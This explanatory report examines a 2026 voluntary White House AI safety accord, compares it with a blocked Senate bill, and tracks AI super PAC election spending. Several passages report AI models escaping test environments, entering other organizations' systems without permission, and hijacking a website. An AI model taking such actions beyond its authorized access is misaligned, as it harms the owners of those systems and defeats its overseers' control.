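- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia

That day, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The day before, the company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

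### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. The signers begin by declaring that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, they continue, should implement four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how well they do what their developers intend. It does so during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
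2. **An internal review team.** The company empowers a team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that any problems get fixed.
3. **An outside auditor.** The company partners with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It oversees them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

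Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the accord lacks the legal rules that specify what company accounts must contain and who may audit them, and that require companies selling shares to the public to publish the results.

The clause about hacking is evidently a response to the summer's incidents. Mascellino notes that three of the six companies had disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission.

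### What the wording commits OpenAI to

"Should implement" is weak language for a promise, since it describes what any responsible company ought to do. The accord's last sentence is firmer, with the signers writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. OpenAI therefore promised to set up all four layers but did not accept a legal duty to do so, although Webindia123's article, from the Indian news agency ANI, uses the words "mandates" and "required".

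Each company would find its own auditor. The signers did not say what qualifications an auditor needs, who would pay, or what would make it "independent". OpenAI's plan for Congress is stricter on this point because CAISI would certify the technical assessors. California's AB 1405, which sets independence rules for auditors, may fill part of the gap.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A laboratory with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. The accord does not define an unacceptable level of risk or require a company to delay a model that the auditor considers dangerous.

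The findings go to the board committee. The signers wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But they did not promise to publish an audit or show one to the government, so people outside the company would have to trust its word that the auditor was satisfied.

The accord obliges the company to fix anything that goes wrong, but it sets no deadline and does not require the company to tell anyone. The hacking clause seems to cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, even though it happened during an evaluation and not in training or deployment, because the clause is not limited to any stage of a model's life cycle. The second and fourth layers might have helped to prevent the break-in. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that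 OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that executives had pushed for faster testing. A review team with real authority and a direct line to the directors would have been harder to ignore than the staff were.

But the accord would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, the government or the public. It also would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents hijacked a German website in the spring.

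Duball also reports that nobody announced a way of enforcing the commitments. Trump said that when people put frontier models to bad use, "we are going to nab them", and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face some legal risk. So might a company that made the same false claim to investors before a share offering. But the accord's wording is so loose that a regulator would struggle to prove that anyone had broken it.

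Existing law still applies when a model does damage. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in San Francisco over Hugging Face. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating a California law against computer fraud and argue that it is no defense that a model acted autonomously. They did not need the accord to bring the case, and the accord is unlikely to help them much.

### "Morally binding"

The accord carries no penalty for breaking it, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". He said that AI companies "have to self-police", and when a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

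He also gave a more substantial reason, saying "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a real problem for any inspector and part of why qualified auditors are scarce. But it is an odd defense of this accord, because the third layer depends on an outsider examining the models.

The executives presented the accord as a first step. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg said. Huang argued that innovation and safety do not conflict, because companies also have to invent the technology that makes AI safer. He said that developers were "moving together as one". If they are, the accord is useful, because a laboratory that slows down to test its models loses less ground when its main rivals have promised to test theirs.

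Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including by developing better safety methods. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard of self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

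Robin Jia, Narayanan's university colleague, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and said the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. He says the American people bear the costs of that race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

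Amodei, one of the signers, also sounded unconvinced that the accord had settled much. He said afterward that AI has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them "is still under discussion". Altman was similarly lukewarm in October, calling the accord much better than nothing.

Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. Illinois had also passed a law requiring independent audits of large developers. So the accord probably changed little at the more careful companies. It could do more at a company that had none of the four layers, if its executives meant what they signed.

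"Much better than nothing" is the right comparison only if Congress would have done nothing without the accord. Trump had said earlier that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and he opposed new federal rules. If no law was coming anyway, six companies promising to hire auditors is a small gain. But the accord could also make a law less likely, because politicians could cite it when people ask what they are doing about AI.

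Some evidence of this comes from the day itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had joined the lunch with the executives, would not commit to writing any legislation. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. He also told reporters that an earlier House report on AI legislation was obsolete because the technology had moved on, and that consensus was "elusive". Johnson was not pushing for a safety law before the lunch either, so the accord may only have given him a better answer to questions about legislation.

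### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked the same day

Earlier that Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Under this procedure, the Senate can pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so there was no vote to show how many senators supported the bill. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still.

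The table compares the accord with the bill's main provisions as Roll Call describes them.

| Issue | White House accord | Warner's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | None | Federal law |
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | The AI Safety Board |
| Safety plan | Internal controls of the company's own design | Compulsory for frontier developers |
| Government access before release | None | At least 45 days |
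| Incident reports to the government | None | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Outside audit | Yes, by an auditor the company finds | Not among the reported provisions |
| Board committee | Yes | Not among the reported provisions |

The bill would have required developers to let officials examine a new model at least 45 days before release, report serious incidents by a deadline, and meet technical standards and security controls written by someone else. The accord asks for none of these. If such a law had been in force in the spring, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the government about the German website within a month, though it might not have had to tell the public.

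The accord goes further than Warner's bill on the outside audit and the board committee. Warner described his request as "pared down as possible", so he may have left such provisions for later. A law could easily require both outside audits and government testing, as OpenAI's proposal would. OpenAI's stated policy on testing and incident reports is closer to Warner's bill than to the accord its president signed a few hours later.

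Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, argued against relying on promises, asking whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves if doing so could lower their share price. Even an executive who signed the accord sincerely in September could later, under pressure from investors, choose the cheapest auditor that met its terms.

Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he warned against legislating hastily while the United States was competing with China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a separate bill about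 catastrophic AI risks.

Cruz's point about concentrated power is reasonable, since officials who hold a model for 45 days could find ways to favor one company over another. His complaint about haste is weaker, because he chairs the committee that would normally write such a law. He also insists on dealing with state laws, which is close to OpenAI's position on pre-emption. Gold and Wu report that OpenAI was supporting bipartisan committee talks, which were probably about the bill Cruz described. OpenAI could therefore sincerely want mandatory rules and still prefer Cruz's version to Warner's.

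Some Republicans wanted more than voluntary promises. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued in *The Washington Post* that day for mandatory testing of models before deployment, on national security grounds. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, whose position was closer to the accord, suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could work within and perhaps adding some form of certification.

### What Brockman himself has said about oversight

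OpenAI, through Altman and Lehane, has called for a binding federal law on AI safety. Brockman is not known to have done so publicly.

He came closest in July 2026, when he praised in *Fortune* a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the federal government's role.

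Brockman's praise for FINRA is compatible with either binding law or a voluntary arrangement, depending on which parts of FINRA he had in mind. Federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overturn its decisions. An AI regulator with the same powers would need an act of Congress, so if Brockman wanted the whole model, he was in effect supporting binding law. But companies could also form a voluntary group inspired by FINRA and write standards without any new law.

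The accord is much closer to a voluntary club than to FINRA. The six companies agreed to meet regularly and work out safety standards and best practices as models improve, which is one of the things FINRA does for brokers. But they created no body that could inspect or punish members. If Brockman meant in July that AI needs something like FINRA, the accord he signed in September is considerably weaker than what he called for.

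His interviews with *WIRED* in February and with Ben Thompson in September do not provide the missing information. The signing would have been a natural occasion for him to say more, but neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Duball quotes him. Both quote Amodei on the accord, and Duball also quotes Zuckerberg and Huang.

The accord Brockman signed includes one sentence about legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This wording is much more tentative than Lehane's post of September 9. Someone who knew only the accord would conclude that OpenAI was in no hurry for a law.

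This is weak evidence of Brockman's own views. He signed on behalf of OpenAI, and a text that also needs the signatures of five other companies and a president opposed to regulation will usually include only what the most reluctant of them can accept. Given Trump's views, any mention of future laws may have been a small victory for the companies that wanted one. Still, the sentence left Brockman free to tell reporters, in his own name, that he thought the time for a law had already come. Amodei, who signed the same text, at least used the occasion to warn about the risks.

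Brockman signed the accord in his official capacity for OpenAI, whereas the company calls his donation personal. The accord is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to promise in public, but not of what Brockman would like Congress to do.

### Since the signing

Trump said on September 29 that he would name someone to oversee the accord within days, after consulting the industry, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". It is unclear whether he has appointed either. An overseer could make up for some of the accord's weaknesses, for example by collecting the auditors' reports and publishing a summary, but the accord does not commit the companies to giving an overseer any information.

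There is no simple way to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise. The signers set no date for the first audit or the first joint meeting, and the reports go to the companies' own directors. A company that had done nothing by December could say it was still choosing an auditor. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by naming its auditor and board committee members and publishing at least the auditor's conclusions.

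OpenAI has made another voluntary commitment, separate from the White House accord. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on December 4 that the company had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" of AI, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

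## How Leading the Future spent its money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent roughly $30 million on the 2026 congressional elections, most of it in the primaries. WYSU (2026), citing the campaign finance group OpenSecrets, reported on June 22 that the network had spent $23.5 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites *WIRED* for about $10 million more on the general election, which brings the total to about $33 million. Transformer's tracker suggests a lower total. *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) uses that tracker to put spending by all the groups that want fewer AI rules at nearly $28 million, and Leading the Future was the largest of them. OpenSecrets and Transformer probably count different payments.

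Many news reports instead give a figure of $79 million, which is the total for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). White writes the newsletter Citation Needed and runs its election-money tracker. Her total includes Public First, the rival network that favors stronger safeguards and sometimes spent directly against Leading the Future. Leading the Future itself was active in at least 48 races in October.

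By the end of June, the network's main committee had sent $20 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm. Spending on candidates seems to have been less even. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, though these totals are not limited to Leading the Future.

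By contrast, White counts $50.2 million from all AI super PACs as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. But nearly half of the Democratic total went to one primary in New York, and she apparently counts spending against one Democrat there as help for the others.

Stan reports that the network had just over $20 million left after the election. Its super PACs had raised about $76 million, so it had spent some $55 million, far more than the trackers count as spending on federal races. Part of the difference went to lawyers, consultants and state politics. WYSU reports that the network funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The rest is hard to trace. *The Intercept* found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super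 PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint with the FEC about payments of this kind.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

About a quarter of the network's federal spending went to one race, the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

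Leading the Future told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). That is a reason to dislike the RAISE Act, a state law, but not much of a reason to oppose Bores, who was running for Congress. The network must have objected to the kind of federal law he would support, or to the chance that he would vote against overriding the states, or it wanted to make an example of him. By June it had endorsed the RAISE Act, yet it was still adding to its spending against him in the last week of the campaign.

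Bores thought the spending was meant to make an example of him, and he warned that it would deter other legislators from trying to regulate the industry. Fairshake had used the same method in 2024, and it can work even if the target wins. At least one legislator was not deterred. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had pressed him to drop, criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate and won.

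Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, almost twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country. He counted $21.3 million of that as spent for or against Bores, slightly less than Sataua did.

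Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won the primary, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million and kept out the candidate with the most experience of writing AI rules, but the nomination still went to someone who wants such rules, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

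The network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. A critic quoted by Axios took this as a sign that "they know they were not responsible" for it. That is possible, but the network also wants Democratic allies, which gave it another reason to keep quiet about helping to beat a Democrat. Bores later told *The Intercept* that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has good reason to see it that way, though he probably would not have become nationally known without the spending.

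### What the advertisements talked about

Some of Leading the Future's advertisements had little to do with AI. Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, and its closest reference was to Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 running the advertisement, and Gober won the nomination.

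A super PAC will talk about whatever moves voters. In a Republican primary in Texas, that is loyalty to Trump. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Bores's weak point was his past work for Palantir, a data analysis company he said he had quit over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors.

Fortune (2026) described the AI and cryptocurrency groups' strategy of avoiding the subject in the Illinois primaries as "coy", and reported that their spending drew criticism anyway.

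This makes the primaries a poor guide to public opinion about AI rules. Texans who voted for Gober because of the advertisement were choosing him as a Trump supporter. Gober presumably knew who had paid for it and why.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and copied its structure, with one group that spends on Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and another that spends on Republicans, Defending Our Values. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. By October, Anthropic had given at least $40 million. Rozen calls Public First Action a political action committee, but WYSU and Sledge describe it as a nonprofit.

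Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its $40 million on the condition that none of it go to elections. A nonprofit can spend such a gift on lobbying or on advertisements about legislation, but Public First's super PACs then have to find other donors for their campaigns. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because the gift lets the nonprofit spend its unrestricted money on something other than lobbying. Still, Anthropic's gift came from a company and, at least on paper, paid for no campaign advertising, whereas the Brockmans gave $25 million of their own money to a committee that exists to influence elections. Dario Amodei's personal gift of $1 million to the Public First network is a closer equivalent to their donation.

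Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include some OpenAI employees, was much smaller than either network. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary.

### The three candidates Reuters named

The three candidates that Rozen names do not fully support her statement that Leading the Future backs opponents of AI restrictions.

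Andy Barr, the Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky, wants federal law to override state AI rules. Someone who holds that view could vote for a federal law that requires testing and yearly audits, or for one that imposes no duties on developers.

Julia Letlow, running for the Senate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, running for the House in Washington state, say on their campaign websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. This suggests that they would be harder to persuade than Bores, but almost every politician opposes heavy-handed regulation, and the phrase does not rule out a law that applies only to a handful of laboratories, which is how OpenAI describes its own proposal.

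Rozen documents one candidate who opposes state rules and two who oppose rules they consider excessive. She quotes none of the three opposing a specific federal duty on AI developers. They may well oppose such duties, and Leading the Future may have good private reasons to think so. A fair test would be to ask each candidate whether Congress should require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before release.

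Rozen does not say how much each candidate received. Rouhandeh found that pro-AI groups had spent $4.5 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, more than three times as much as for anyone else, so by that count Barr, Letlow and McKinney should each have received less than $1.5 million. Before the primaries, Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $2 million in total on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, and $750,000 on House primaries in California and Washington. The money for Letlow and McKinney probably came out of those sums.

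All three probably won in November. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) lists the competitive races that candidates backed by the AI and cryptocurrency groups lost, and those still too close to call the next morning. None of the three races is in either category, which suggests forecasters already expected Republicans to win them. White writes that the two industries' super PACs were undefeated in races they were always going to win. Barr's hardest contest was his primary, where cryptocurrency super PACs also backed him, so Leading the Future could claim only part of the credit.

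Not all of the candidates the network supports are strong boosters of the industry. In May it endorsed Ritchie Torres, the only Democrat for whom pro-AI groups spent more than $1 million. *Newsweek* rates members of Congress from one (AI skeptic) to five (AI booster) and gives Torres 3.4, which is friendly to the industry but not extreme.

### South Carolina and the other close races

Among candidates in competitive general elections, the network spent the most on Graham, who took the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's data-center committee, spent $4.8 million on her. White's count on the morning after the election was nearly $4.1 million.

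In an August debate Graham said, "We need to build data centers." The industry valued her for that position, which concerns land, electricity and water more than the safety of AI models. Rouhandeh notes that she had not been in Congress long enough to have much of a record on AI. Nothing he reports suggests that she opposed federal safety duties.

Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. An outside group supporting Andrews ran an advertisement claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". A late-October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena had the candidates tied at 48% in a state that usually elects Republicans easily, and Andrews went on to win.

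The table shows the network's spending in this race and three other close races. The vote shares are from the morning after the election, when officials were still counting votes.

| Race | Candidate the network backed | Its spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4,801,981 | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
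| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

About 96% of the money in these four races went to candidates who lost, though Graham alone accounts for more than three quarters of it.

It is unclear whether the AI money cost Graham her seat. Andrews used it against her, and the issue was a bad one for Republicans. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers in their own area, and on election day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. But Republicans did badly generally. They lost control of both the House and the Senate, and lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, where Leading the Future was not a major spender. Andrews could have attacked Graham's remark about data centers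 even if nobody had paid for advertisements. Graham also lost despite the $13 million that the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent trying to defeat Andrews.

The $4.8 million may have won Graham some votes through the advertisements and lost her others through the nickname. The result alone does not show which effect was larger.

### Why wins and losses are weak evidence

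In most of the races where AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money, their candidate would probably have won without it. White gives the example of Dan Koh, who led a Democratic primary in Massachusetts by 15 to 20 points. Think Big spent more than $700,000 on him. If he won, the money probably made no difference, but the network could still count him as a success.

Such a count can be misleading, because a group can get a high success rate by giving small amounts to many safe incumbents. Fairshake's spokesman, for example, said after the election that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates.

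Losses can also be a misleading measure of the money's influence. Buckhout won the primary in which Leading the Future supported her but lost in November, so whether she counts as a success depends on the election. Bores lost although the AI money on his side far exceeded the money against him. His defeat was perhaps a humiliation for Public First, but Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate.

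Campaign money can also influence members of Congress without changing any election result. White thinks these groups spend on candidates who are sure to win partly to buy or reward loyalty. Members who were never at risk of losing may still remember who helped them, and those who watched the Bores race may keep its outcome in mind. This influence would be most likely to appear in votes on AI bills in the next Congress, but it will be hard to separate from what members already believed.

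### What people made of the results

*WIRED* concluded that the network had not really affected the midterms. That seems right for the general election, since most of the $10 million went to safe seats. The conclusion is less certain for the primaries, where the network spent much more and a few million dollars can introduce an unknown candidate to a small electorate.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $857,426 supporting Moskowitz's opponent in Florida, who lost, and $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary who then lost the general election. Stan, drawing on Sataua's tally of the closest races, notes that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost.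 Voters seem to have been rejecting Republicans regardless of the candidates' views on AI audits.

White's verdict that the industries "got clobbered" in competitive races also may not fully apply to Leading the Future, because she combines AI with cryptocurrency. The largest loss was the $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent in Ohio. In Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, the AI money behind losing Republicans came from Alliance for a Better Future, a separate super PAC.

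In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan's paraphrase. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future. Altman was judging whether the money was effective, not whether Leading the Future wanted the right laws. He could have meant that it was failing to elect candidates friendly to the industry or that it was making the industry more disliked, and by October there was some evidence for both.

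Leading the Future may have reached a similar conclusion. Sataua reports that by October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That would explain why the group stayed away from close contests, where its support might hurt the candidates it backed. It may also have been saving for the next elections, or keeping a reserve large enough to worry members of the new Congress.

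Either way, if the Brockmans had paid the second $25 million, much of it would probably still be in the bank.
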